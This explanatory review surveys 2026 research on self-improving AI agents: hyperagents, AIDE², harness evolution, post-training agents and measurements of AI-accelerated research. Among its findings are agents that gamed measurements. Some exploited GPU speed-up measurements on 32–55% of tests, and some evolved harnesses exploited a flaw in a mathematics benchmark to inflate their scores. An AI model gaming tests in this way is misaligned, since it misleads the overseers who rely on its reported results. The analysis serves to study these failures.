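Two experiments from 2026 directly test whether an agent has become better at improving agents. In the first, Zhang and colleagues developed an editing procedure on one set of tasks and then tried it on a very different set, where it did far better than the original procedure. In the second, Srikanth and colleagues used an agent that AIDE² had improved to run further rounds of improvement, and it did no better than a human-built agent. Much of the difference probably comes from the baselines, because the original procedure in the first experiment was very weak and the human-built agent in the second was very good.

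### An editing procedure that can change

The Darwin Gödel Machine lets a coding agent rewrite its own code, but the step that selects what to rewrite is fixed. Before each edit, a language model follows a human-written prompt to pick one improvement to the agent's coding ability. Targeting coding ability makes little sense if the agent's task is to review papers.

Zhang and colleagues removed the fixed step. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. At the start, the meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code. It also receives the location of earlier results and the number of rounds left. The system keeps an archive of agents, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. The language models, the tasks, the scoring and the rule that picks the next parent stay fixed.

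The team ran this system for 100 rounds on two tasks at once. It had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and write reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns. The robot had to learn to walk forward during the search, but to raise its body as high as possible in the final test. The table gives median test scores from five runs.

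| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with its fixed prompt rewritten for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, but the original meta agent does all the editing | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without the archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The robot scores are more informative because the starting agent sometimes wrote a working reward function. An editable meta agent scored 0.372, compared with 0.213 for a fixed one. But the Darwin Gödel Machine did nearly as well after people rewrote its prompt, and the remaining differences on both tasks could be due to chance. Hyperagents therefore saved people the work of adapting the procedure to each domain, but did not clearly outperform one adapted by hand.

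During these runs, the meta agents built tools for their own use, including code to analyse earlier results, a record of scores across rounds, and a memory file for conclusions and plans. In one entry, a meta agent wrote that the latest version accepted 94% of papers and that its accuracy had fallen to 52%, then planned a stricter approach. Another tool raised a warning when almost all predictions were the same. Such tools could help with many tasks besides paper review.

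### Fifty attempts at a new task

To measure how good a meta agent is at its job, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k:

imp@k = max S(A′) − S(A)

Here A is the first task agent, S is the test score, and A′ ranges over up to k new task agents that the meta agent produces from A and its descendants. In practice, the selected agent is the one that scores best on separate validation tasks. The meta agent is fixed during the test, so the result does not depend on how well it would improve itself.

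The new task was to grade solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. The agent gives each solution one of four grades, and its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts. From each of the five earlier runs, the team carried over one hyperagent, chosen for how much its descendants had improved on its score, on average. The team multiplied each descendant's gain by 0.6 for every edit separating it from the ancestor, so a descendant two edits away with a score 0.10 higher contributed 0.036 to the average. The results therefore describe hyperagents selected for their descendants' gains, rather than typical ones.

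The team then separated the two parts of each hyperagent by undoing all the edits to one part or the other.

| Carried over from the earlier runs | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

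Comparing the first and third rows tests for upward transfer, because the old and new meta agents both edit the same task agent. All five runs with a new meta agent beat all five with the old one. If the old and new meta agents were equally good, the probability of this result would be 1 in 252. No experiment with learned optimizers has produced such clear evidence that an improver became better at improving something else.

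Agents carried over from the Darwin Gödel Machine runs that used the rewritten prompt had a median imp@50 of 0.0. This fits the idea that much of the guidance on what to change had come from the prompt, which the agents could not edit. Any skill in the prompt came from people and applied only to the tasks they had in mind.

### A zero caused by formatting

The size of the gain is misleading, however. The starting agent scored 0.0 because it did not give its answers in the required format, so its score doesn't measure how well the underlying model could grade. A single edit to fix the format could have raised the score a great deal. The benchmark's own grader, a carefully written prompt with some code to read the answer, scored 0.670 on the same test. Fifty rounds with a transferred meta agent typically produced a slightly lower score.

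The formatting problem may also explain why the original meta agent made so little progress. The system tries each new agent on 10 tasks, and if the agent gets none of them right, it receives a zero for the rest as well. Until an edit fixes the format, every version scores zero, so the scores don't show which edits are useful. A meta agent that examines earlier results before it edits can find the fault directly. Examining results first is a general improvement to an editing procedure, but a basic one, and the human-built agent that runs AIDE²'s outer loop does it from the start.

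In one experiment that started above a score of zero, Zhang and colleagues combined a transferred meta agent with the benchmark's own grader and ran the system for 200 rounds. The test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700. On the full benchmark, which includes the tasks that guided the search, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The system can therefore improve on a good starting point, but we can't tell how much the transferred meta agent contributed because there was no matching run with the original one.

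The comparisons are also by round rather than by amount of computation. An evolved agent can make more calls to the language model in each round, up to a time limit, so some of its advantage may come from working longer on each edit.

### A head start or a higher ceiling?

The team also ran hyperagents on mathematics grading for 200 rounds and let the meta agents keep changing. Runs that started from transferred hyperagents reached a median score of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those that started from the original agent, a difference that is not statistically significant. The original agent had made almost no progress while its meta agent was fixed, but it nearly matched the transferred hyperagents once it could edit its meta agent.

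The most obvious explanation is that the transfer gave only a head start. The transferred hyperagents came from runs of 100 rounds, so they had up to 300 rounds of development in total, compared with 200 for their competitors. If so, transfer saves work only if several new domains reuse the same meta agent.

But a meta agent that stayed better throughout could produce the same result if both groups were approaching a ceiling. Suppose the best possible score is 0.65 and each group starts at zero and closes the gap exponentially, one with a time constant of 20 rounds and the other with 60. After 50 rounds their scores are 0.60 and 0.37, but after 200 they are 0.65 and 0.63. The final scores are close even though one group closed its remaining gap at three times the rate of the other throughout.

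Scores may have hit a ceiling. The same language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, did all the grading, and even the carefully written prompt scored only 0.670. Zhang and colleagues report that progress levels off within a few hundred rounds and suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible. The statistical test is also weak, because with five pairs of runs, a signed-rank test can reach the usual 5% threshold only if one side wins every pair. The result could therefore reflect a head start, a lasting advantage or both, and distinguishing them would require a task with more room for improvement.

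The team also let hyperagents rewrite the rule that picks the next parent, which was fixed in the other experiments. Starting from random selection, hyperagents in every run reinvented a well-known formula that favours high scores but gives a bonus to options with few trials. The average test score across paper review and robot rewards was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the rewritten rules and 0.532 with the team's own rule. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the order is consistent with self-editing easily improving on a poor method and struggling to match a good one.

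### AIDE² and its 99 proposals

AIDE² is a harder test because its outer loop already used a good method, a research agent that Weco AI had developed over two years and uses in its product. The loop rewrote AIDE₀, a simplified version of an older agent. AIDE₀ always worked on the best program it had found so far, and its prompts contained the full history of earlier attempts.

Srikanth and colleagues counted the costs of both the language model and running programs towards each task's fixed budget, so an agent could not get a better grade by spending more. The outer loop used Claude Opus 4.7, while the research agents used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash because testing them cost far more than rewriting them.

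The main run accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. It finished with a grade of 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-built agent. Two more runs with the same set-up accepted only two and four rewrites.

The final agent, AIDE₈₅, searches more broadly than AIDE₀. It divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a new strategy on the best program so far. It also replaces the full history with a short summary, which made prompts about 7 times shorter on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can pay for more attempts. But one accepted change, a rule meant to avoid choosing programs that had scored well by luck, never affected which program the agent chose.

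The grade of 0.778 is probably a little too high because it is the best of many noisy grades, an advantage the human-built agent's grade did not have. The four outside benchmarks, which covered programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and a physics-based weather model, are therefore a better test. AIDE₈₅ matched or beat the human-built agent on all four. On the weather model, AIDE₈₅ found nearly the same improvement in all three attempts, while the human-built agent found a comparable one at most once.

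A safety-related measure also improved. On 38 tests with programs for graphics processors, the team checked whether the speed-ups an agent had measured held up in real training runs. AIDE₀ exploited the measurement on 55% of the tests and AIDE₈₅ on 32%. The human-built agent did so on 39%, only about three tests more than AIDE₈₅.

However, progress was uneven in later rounds. AIDE₄₇, the best agent from the first half of the run, did better than AIDE₈₅ on the machine-learning competitions and the weather model. The last two accepted rewrites therefore raised the grade but did not help on half of the outside benchmarks.

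### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues tested upward transfer with what they call the ignition test, which compared an improved agent, AIDE₄₇, with the human-built agent. Each run lasted 50 steps and began with the agent in charge rewriting a copy of AIDE₄₇. The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ in charge and 0.782 with the human-built agent in charge.

As a rough additional comparison, the human-built agent in the main run continued to rewrite AIDE₄₇ for another 52 steps after step 47 and reached 0.778. All three figures are very close, so AIDE₄₇ seems to have been about as good at this job as the product of two years of human work. That is an achievement for a system that started from a simplified agent, but it is not evidence that the next round would go faster than the last.

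AIDE₄₇ may need only about half as many proposals as the human-built agent to get equally far. With AIDE₄₇ in charge, the average grade came close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent. The team does not consider this difference established, because results vary too much across the three runs for each agent. If the difference is real, it resembles the earlier result that transferred hyperagents learned faster but finished at a similar level.

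The ignition test may also have left out one of AIDE²'s advantages. Shorter prompts allow more attempts under a fixed dollar budget, but the test gave both sides the same number of steps. If AIDE₄₇ already kept its prompts short, it could not use the savings to make more proposals.

### How noise in both loops hides the answer

The ignition test is noisy at two levels. In the inner loop, the same research agent can find a good program on one attempt and miss it on the next, so its grade varies. In the outer loop, luck partly determines whether the agent in charge comes up with a useful rewrite within 50 steps. The main run accepted seven rewrites, while its two repeats, which used the same outer-loop agent, accepted two and four.

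Noisy grades can hide a real improvement almost completely. Suppose the agent in charge proposes 50 rewrites, of which 49 have a true grade of 0.760 and one has a true grade of 0.770. If each measured grade is typically off by 0.01, the system picks the better rewrite only about 13% of the time. The highest measured grade would average around 0.783 with or without the better rewrite, because including it raises that average by less than 0.001. The highest grade therefore wouldn't show whether the agent had found a real improvement. Choosing a rewrite whose measured grade is too high also makes later progress harder, because new proposals must beat that grade.

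Variation between whole runs makes the comparison even harder. If final grades have a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 0.008. A clear difference would have to be at least two standard errors, or 0.016, which is more than a fifth of the 0.075 that the main run gained in 99 steps. A decisive test would need many more runs, and Srikanth and colleagues would also want to grade each run's final agent on outside benchmarks.

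### Rewriting the harness or simply trying again

An outer loop makes a very large number of attempts at its tasks, and language models often do better with more attempts even if nobody changes the harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested whether rewriting adds anything beyond this. (They are not the team that built the Huxley-Gödel Machine.) They gave four methods the same budget of five attempts per task:

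- **Parallel sampling** makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- **Sequential refinement** makes five attempts in a row, each with a summary of the one before.
- **Harness evolution** attempts all the tasks with one shared harness and rewrites it between rounds.
- **Harness scaling** rewrites a separate harness for each task.

The team tested agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and averaged the results across three language models. In one version the agents had to judge their own work, and in the other they could check each attempt against the task's tests. The table shows how many tasks they solved at least once in five attempts.

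| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Harness evolution came last among the four methods in both versions. Without tests, it was slightly worse than a single attempt with the original harness. With tests, it solved many more tasks than a single attempt, but five independent attempts without rewriting solved more.

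This comparison leaves out the main advantage of a better harness, which is that people can reuse it without paying for extra attempts on every new task. Wang and colleagues therefore also evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, used 10 others to select the best one, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the harness was evolved. One model gained 1.2 points, one lost 1.4 and one stayed the same.

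The result is compatible with AIDE²'s gains on outside benchmarks. Five rounds is a short search, and a test on 34 tasks could easily miss an improvement of a few points. The team also tested only one method of harness evolution, and the models already did well on Terminal-Bench with a very simple harness. But the result does show that a higher score after many rounds of rewriting is weak evidence that the rewriting caused the gain. AIDE² controls for part of this by giving every research agent the same budget per task, but Srikanth and colleagues did not test what AIDE₀ could have achieved with the money spent on the outer loop.

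### Where the gains come from

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines where the gains come from by comparing the original and evolved harnesses with two modified versions. One is the original harness with as much computation as the evolved one uses. The other is the evolved harness without any tricks that work only on the benchmark. An AI agent looks for such tricks, and a person checks its findings.

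Suppose the original harness scores 40 and the evolved one 70. If extra computation alone raises the original to 45, it accounts for 5 points of the 30-point gain. If the evolved harness falls to 55 without its tricks, overfitting accounts for another 15. A generally better harness could account for at most the remaining 10 points, and for less if the search for tricks missed some.

The team applied this method to three systems for harness evolution, with 11 language models and four benchmarks. In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%, which leaves about 32%. The results varied a lot between benchmarks, and on SWE-bench most of the gain remained after both deductions. But in two of these cases, the evolved harness did worse than the original on new problems even though the entire gain remained.

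One blatant trick exploited a flaw in a mathematics benchmark. In 21 of the 35 questions that guided the search, one option was that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proven. This option was always the right answer, and all three systems learned to choose it. The new test questions had the same flaw. With one small model, the evolved harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that had this option, but only 22 of the other 71. A test on new questions from the same benchmark would therefore have made the harness look much better at mathematics than it was.

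One of the three systems is especially relevant to self-improvement because Claude Opus 4.8 both used the harness and rewrote it. Its score on the mathematics benchmark rose by 48.6 points, all from overfitting. Three quarters of its gain on a test of creative associations came from extra computation, and its SWE-bench score did not improve.

A common safeguard is to choose the final harness by its score on separate validation tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did for mathematics grading. Ding and colleagues found that doing so improved performance on new tasks in 10 of 16 cases and reduced it in the other six. Tests in a different domain are more convincing, because a trick that depends on one benchmark's flaws is unlikely to work there. The transfers from paper review and robots to mathematics grading, and from AIDE²'s selection tasks to weather forecasting, are stronger evidence than higher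 scores on the original tasks.

### Unfamiliar games

Rewriting the harness was much more useful in games whose rules the agent had to discover. Wang and colleagues gave each method up to 2,000 actions per game on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where scores depend on how efficiently an agent solves each level compared with people. With Claude Opus 4.8, sequential refinement scored 43.3 and harness scaling scored 77.5. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 21.1 and 38.2.

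Part of this gain came from memory, which the team had switched off for sequential refinement. With memory but no other changes to the harness, the two models scored 59.3 and 25.9. Letting them write their own tools and instructions as well added 18.2 and 12.3 points. For example, the agents wrote programs that compared successive images of a game or kept track of routes. On a second set of five games, with 12 hours for each, harness scaling raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

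The team suggests that these games suit harness evolution because they are hard, unfamiliar and provide detailed feedback. On Terminal-Bench, the models may already have most of the knowledge a better harness could provide. But each harness was written for a single game, and the team did not try it on any other. The agents got better at the game they were playing, but the experiment did not test whether they also got better at writing harnesses.

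## What changes when agents retrain the model as well as the code around it?

A better harness can only bring out abilities that the language model already has. AIDE² and hyperagents both kept their language models fixed, which may be one reason their progress levelled off. Liu and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a harness, and AI companies improve both. In this larger loop, agents help with the research that produces the next model:

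1. Agents write code, prepare data and run experiments, mostly on small models.
2. Researchers choose the most promising changes and combine them in a full-size training run.
3. The company tests the new model and gives it to its researchers.
4. Agents that run on the new model work on its successor.

Some of the earlier problems are milder when agents also retrain the model. A harness edit usually adds one tool or habit, but a new model may be better at reading logs, finding bugs and designing experiments all at once. The model's ability can decide whether self-improvement works at all, as STOP's results with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed. The checks are also stronger. When VeLO trained another optimizer, nothing stopped a bad update from taking effect, but a company can try a change on thousands of test problems and have people examine the results before committing to a full-size run.

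Researchers still test most changes on smaller models and shorter runs, and a change that helps there may fail at full scale. Feedback is also slow. If each new model takes six months, ten generations take five years.

### A 1% shorter training run

Google DeepMind measured one pass through this loop with AlphaEvolve, a coding agent it introduced in 2025. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, Google's family of language models, and its developers used it to speed up Gemini's training. It keeps a database of programs, uses Gemini to modify them, and scores each new version with an automatic test.

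AlphaEvolve was used to speed up a kernel, a low-level program that multiplies matrices on Google's chips. The kernel divides each large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that picks the size. Its developers collected matrix shapes from real use, guided the search with half of them and kept the other half for evaluation. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, compared with months for engineers. The rule changes only how the kernel divides the work, so it cannot make the answer wrong.

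The two percentages imply that this kernel takes up only about 5% of training time, so even an instantaneous version would have saved no more than that. Larger savings require improving many other parts of training.

A shorter training run could eventually improve AlphaEvolve itself, since Google could train a slightly stronger Gemini for the same money. AlphaEvolve does depend on the strength of its language models, and it did worse at finding fast ways to multiply matrices when its developers restricted it to a small one. But they did not measure whether the 1% saving helped AlphaEvolve find the next one. They describe the gains as moderate and say that feedback takes months. Ten more rounds that each saved 1% would shorten training by about 10%, which is valuable at Google's scale, but the tenth round would be no faster than the first.

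### Good execution, few changes of plan

Agents can also decide how to train a model. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,338 attempts at post-training. Post-training takes a model that has only learned to continue text and teaches it to follow instructions or solve problems. Each agent had ten hours on one graphics processor to improve one of four models on one of seven benchmarks.

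The team distinguishes an agent's strategy from its execution. The strategy is the choice of training algorithm, data source and training stages. Execution is everything else, such as setting the learning rate, formatting data and fixing bugs. If an agent never leaves its first strategy s₁, its shortfall from the best possible score V* splits into two parts:

V* − V = [V* − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − V]

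V is the agent's score, and V*(s₁) is the best score its strategy, s₁, allows. Suppose the best possible score with any strategy is 90, s₁ can reach at most 70, and the agent reaches 65. Better execution can add up to 5 points, but the other 20 require a different strategy.

The agents were good at execution. On average, they improved on the original model on all seven benchmarks, although about a third of the attempts never started a training run. But they switched strategy in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of successive training runs (2.1%). The strategy they started with depended more on the agent than on the task. In 72% of cases, Claude Code began by adjusting all of the model's parameters to fit example answers, while in 90% of cases OpenAI's Codex CLI began with a method that trains only a small set of parameters. Even on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems where scores stayed near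 zero, no agent switched more than about 11% of the time.

Sticking to a plan can be sensible when there is time for only a few training runs, so Lim and colleagues tested whether agents would change plans if they had more help. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice, and a second agent that diagnosed each result and suggested changes. The agent had ten hours on four processors to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the team ran each set-up three times.

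| Model | School mathematics | Programming | AIME 2025 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 10.8% | 5.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Post-trained by the agent alone | 64.7% | 32.0% | 3.3% | 48.6% |
| Post-trained by the agent with help | 77.3% | 62.8% | 5.6% | 75.1% |
| Developer's own post-trained version | 88.7% | 66.5% | 33.3% | 100% |

The second agent's help improved execution a great deal but did not change the main agent's strategy. The main agent adopted all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On the programming benchmark, progress had stalled, according to the journal, and the second agent recommended reinforcement learning. The main agent wrote the program for it but never ran it. More computation did not help much. On AIME 2025, about 14 million extra tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) led to one more solved problem.

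Instructions from people worked better. When a reviewer asked for a different strategy before training, the agent carried it out competently and then stuck to it. When the team restarted a run from its midpoint and told the agent to switch to a particular strategy, the new continuation scored higher than the original on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. When they only asked the agent to reconsider, it kept its strategy every time.

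Lim and colleagues conclude that agents can carry out a new strategy but lack "the decision to reopen a committed strategy". The results fit this conclusion, but the midpoint test covered only one run per benchmark, and people chose when to switch and which strategy to try. Some of the 17 points may therefore reflect good human advice. The team also avoided newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, because the models' results varied too much or the models trained on test data. Newer agents might switch strategies more readily, but people would still have to check that the agents had not trained on test data.

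This reluctance to switch may be related to short-horizon bias. A new learning rate can add a point to the score within an hour, while a new training method may lower the score until the agent has it working. Lim and colleagues propose having the agent explicitly choose whether to continue or switch after every evaluation. They would train agents on pairs of runs that split at the same point, one continuing and one switching. The agent would learn from the eventual result of each choice, but every training example would require two runs.

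### OpenAI's success rates

People still make most of the strategic decisions inside AI companies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's researchers used agents more and more between January and August 2026, but rarely for high-level planning.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

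This rapid progress must save researchers a lot of time, but the weakest skills limit how much faster a whole project can go. Suppose a project consists of equal amounts of monitoring and serving code, and people do whatever the agents fail to do. At OpenAI's success rates, 48% of the human work remains, so the same staff can finish about 2.1 times as many projects. If agents became perfect at monitoring, 37.5% would remain, and the staff could finish only about 2.7 times as many.

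A rising success rate also doesn't show that progress is compounding, since models that improve at a steady pace can produce the same pattern. Assume that the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, grow by the same factor every seven months. A rise from 23% to 46% multiplies the odds by about 2.9. The same factor in every period gives

9% → 23% → 46% → 71% → 87%

The gains are 14, 23, 25 and 16 points, so progress appears to speed up and then slow down even though the underlying pace is constant. The results would show compounding only if the October agents helped produce the next equally large improvement faster than the March agents did, and the speedup didn't come from extra staff or computers.

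Resources are growing too. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. The Rundown AI notes a similar difficulty with OpenAI's previous report, from September. Experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August, but available computing power had also grown, so it was hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

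### Harder problems and more labour

Research can also become harder as it advances. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the growth of several technologies with the number of researchers working on them. The density of computer chips doubled about every two years for decades, but maintaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over roughly four decades, that is an increase of about 7% a year, or 14% for every doubling of density.

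AI labour could easily grow faster than that. A company can run more copies of its agents within days, while raising and educating a new human researcher takes decades, and each new model makes every copy more capable. If a doubling of capability made the next doubling take 14% more work but made the agents 20% more productive, the next doubling would take about 5% less time. If the agents became only 10% more productive, it would take about 4% longer.

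Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Adding copies of an agent also helps only if the company has enough computing power to test their ideas. A thousand agents that share the same processors may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

### When does an improvement reproduce itself?

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines these effects in a model of AI research. It concerns a small improvement in AI capability and uses three quantities:

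- **Recursive gain, a:** how much the improvement would raise research productivity if a company could make full use of it.
- **Operational closure, χ:** the share of that gain that survives testing, integration and training and helps to produce the next model.
- **Frontier hardness, σ:** how much harder the improvement makes further progress.

Together they give a reproduction number:

R = χa/σ

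An extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next round if R is above 1, but its effect fades from round to round if R is below 1. As a rough example, suppose a is 28% and σ is 14%, the value from computer chips. If 60% of the gain survives, R = 0.6 × 28/14 = 1.2, but if only 40% survives, R is 0.8. Better testing and faster adoption could therefore raise R above 1 even if the models stayed the same.

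More researchers or more computers speed up progress, but in the basic model they don't change R, because they speed up the feedback and use up the easy ideas in equal measure. They also can't get around the delay τ between an improvement and its effect on research. When research is very fast, the extra progress in each cycle is R times that of the cycle before, so its growth rate approaches a limit of

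ln R / τ

With R = 1.2 and a delay of six months, the extra progress doubles every 1.9 years at best. Halving the delay halves the doubling time.

R can also rise and then fall as research advances. In Burtsev's main scenarios, capability x runs from 0 today to 1, the limit of the current research approach. Operational closure rises from 0.5 towards 1, while frontier hardness is 2/(1 − x), so progress gets much harder near the limit. With a = 3, R starts at 0.75, peaks at 1.06 when x is about 0.2, and returns to 0.75 by x = 0.5. The table shows how long capability takes to reach two levels, with a delay of six months.

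| Recursive gain a | Highest R | Years to x = 0.5 | Years to x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The years are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the pace without feedback so that the first level would take 24 years, and no one has directly measured a or σ. Comparing the rows is more useful. In the second row, feedback brings the higher level forward by 22 years even though R never comes close to 1, so AI can speed up AI research substantially without making progress self-amplifying.

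A single company's R can also be misleading, because companies learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and improvements at either one add 0.4 at the other. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1, so progress amplifies itself across the two companies even though neither could sustain it alone.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the larger loop concerns the speed of progress. Staff from the evaluation group METR worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026 to find out how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), relies partly on confidential information, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

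Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, measured on an index of benchmark scores. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways to analyse the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration but considers this very uncertain.

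This is much stronger evidence of feedback than a rising success rate, because it measures how fast models improve rather than how good they are. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also emphasizes that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

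METR's comparison covers only one change of pace, so it can't show whether the feedback will last. If the pace of research in successive periods is 1, 2, 4 and 8, each gain in speed leads to a larger one, as it would with R above 1. If the pace is 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.6, AI has still made research much faster, but the feedback is fading. METR has so far been able to measure only the first two periods, which are the same in both cases.

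## What evidence would show that the limits are being overcome?

Each limit described so far should cause a particular kind of failure, which experiments can look for. For each limit, the table lists one result that would suggest it is being overcome and one that would suggest it still holds.

| Limit | Evidence that it is giving way | Evidence that it still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Instability | Optimizers or agents improve one another for many generations, and failures do not become more frequent | After a few generations, training diverges or agents can no longer edit their code, unless people step in |
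| Short horizon | An improver keeps its lead in runs ten times longer than any used to select it | The lead disappears or reverses in longer runs |
| Poor generalization | Gains appear on families of tasks that played no part in selection | Gains appear only on tasks close to the practised ones |
| No upward transfer | Each improver produces better systems than its predecessor did from the same start | Scores keep rising, but old and new improvers do equally well from the same start |

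One surviving lineage is weak evidence of stability. If each generation has a 5% chance of failing, a lineage still has a 60% chance of lasting ten generations. If 20 independent lineages all last ten generations, the failure rate is probably below 1.5% per generation. With VeLO, Metz and colleagues could do only one full-scale run for each of two designs.

An improved agent's lead over the original can shrink in longer runs merely because both get closer to the maximum score. Yang and Xu tested a robot agent in which a frozen language model controls a simulated arm. The agent improves by rewriting the rules and facts in its harness, and each task has a limit on requests to the model. With 14 requests, the original harness completed 42 of 99 test episodes and three improved harnesses completed 77 to 84. With 20 requests, a limit the agent had not practised with, the original completed 68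 and the improved ones 83 to 89. The lead fell by about half, but the improved harnesses still eliminated 48–68% of the original's failures, compared with 61–74% at the lower limit.

Tests of generalization depend on what counts as a new task. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats two tasks as different only if they require different skills, or the same skills in a different order. Taking a cup from a table is therefore the same task as taking one from the top of a cabinet, but taking one from inside a closed cabinet is a new task because the robot must also open the cabinet. Yang and Xu used 11 task families that their agent had never practised, although five of them resembled practised ones. In a final test, three improved harnesses raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points across all 11 families and by 20 to 28 points on the six least familiar.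 With a different language model, one of these harnesses lowered the score from 21 to 13 of 99 episodes.

### Testing the improver separately

A system could pass the first three tests without becoming better at producing improvers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) explain in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* why even a complete record of a self-improving run may not show whether it has. The system and its improver change together, so researchers see the old improver work only on the old system and the new improver only on the new one. Suppose two versions of a system, A and B, both score zero, but any improver can raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If the old improver worked on A and the new one on B, the new one would look eight times as effective, although the two are equally good.

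Researchers can address this with a swap test, in which they give both improvers copies of the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the systems the improvers produce. The ignition test of AIDE² was a small experiment of this kind.

Few studies compare an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with matched budgets. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four reported this one. Three of the four favoured the later improver, and the fourth, STOP, had mixed results.

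One of the three favourable studies tested MetaRSI, a system that updates an AI's training data, harness and model. In the second round of improvement, the original improver added 4.9 points and an updated one added 7.2. Liu and colleagues report total gains of 20.7 and 26.2 points after five rounds, although the gain per round shrank for both. If both runs shared the first round, the updated improver's lead grew from 2.3 points after round two to 5.5 after round five, or only about 1.1 points per round. This is direct evidence that the updated improver was better, but its advantage does not appear to have compounded.

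### Three published criteria

Sunehag compares how much work each system needs to improve on itself. Positive recursive gain means that a successor improves on itself with less work than its producer could, or improves more with the same amount of work. Recursive improvement requires a chain of such gains, all judged by the same evaluator. If the first improvement takes 50 steps, the number of steps needed for an equally large improvement can fall at most 49 times, so a longer chain must eventually bring larger improvements or rely on more outside information.

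Yang and Xu use six levels that Zhou and colleagues proposed for robots. L0 covers systems that keep no changes of their own, or that depend on people to intervene or label data while they improve. The next four levels depend on what the system changes and where the gain appears:

| The system changes | Gain on the practised task | Gain on different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| How it acts | L1 | L3 |
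| How it improves | L2 | L4 |

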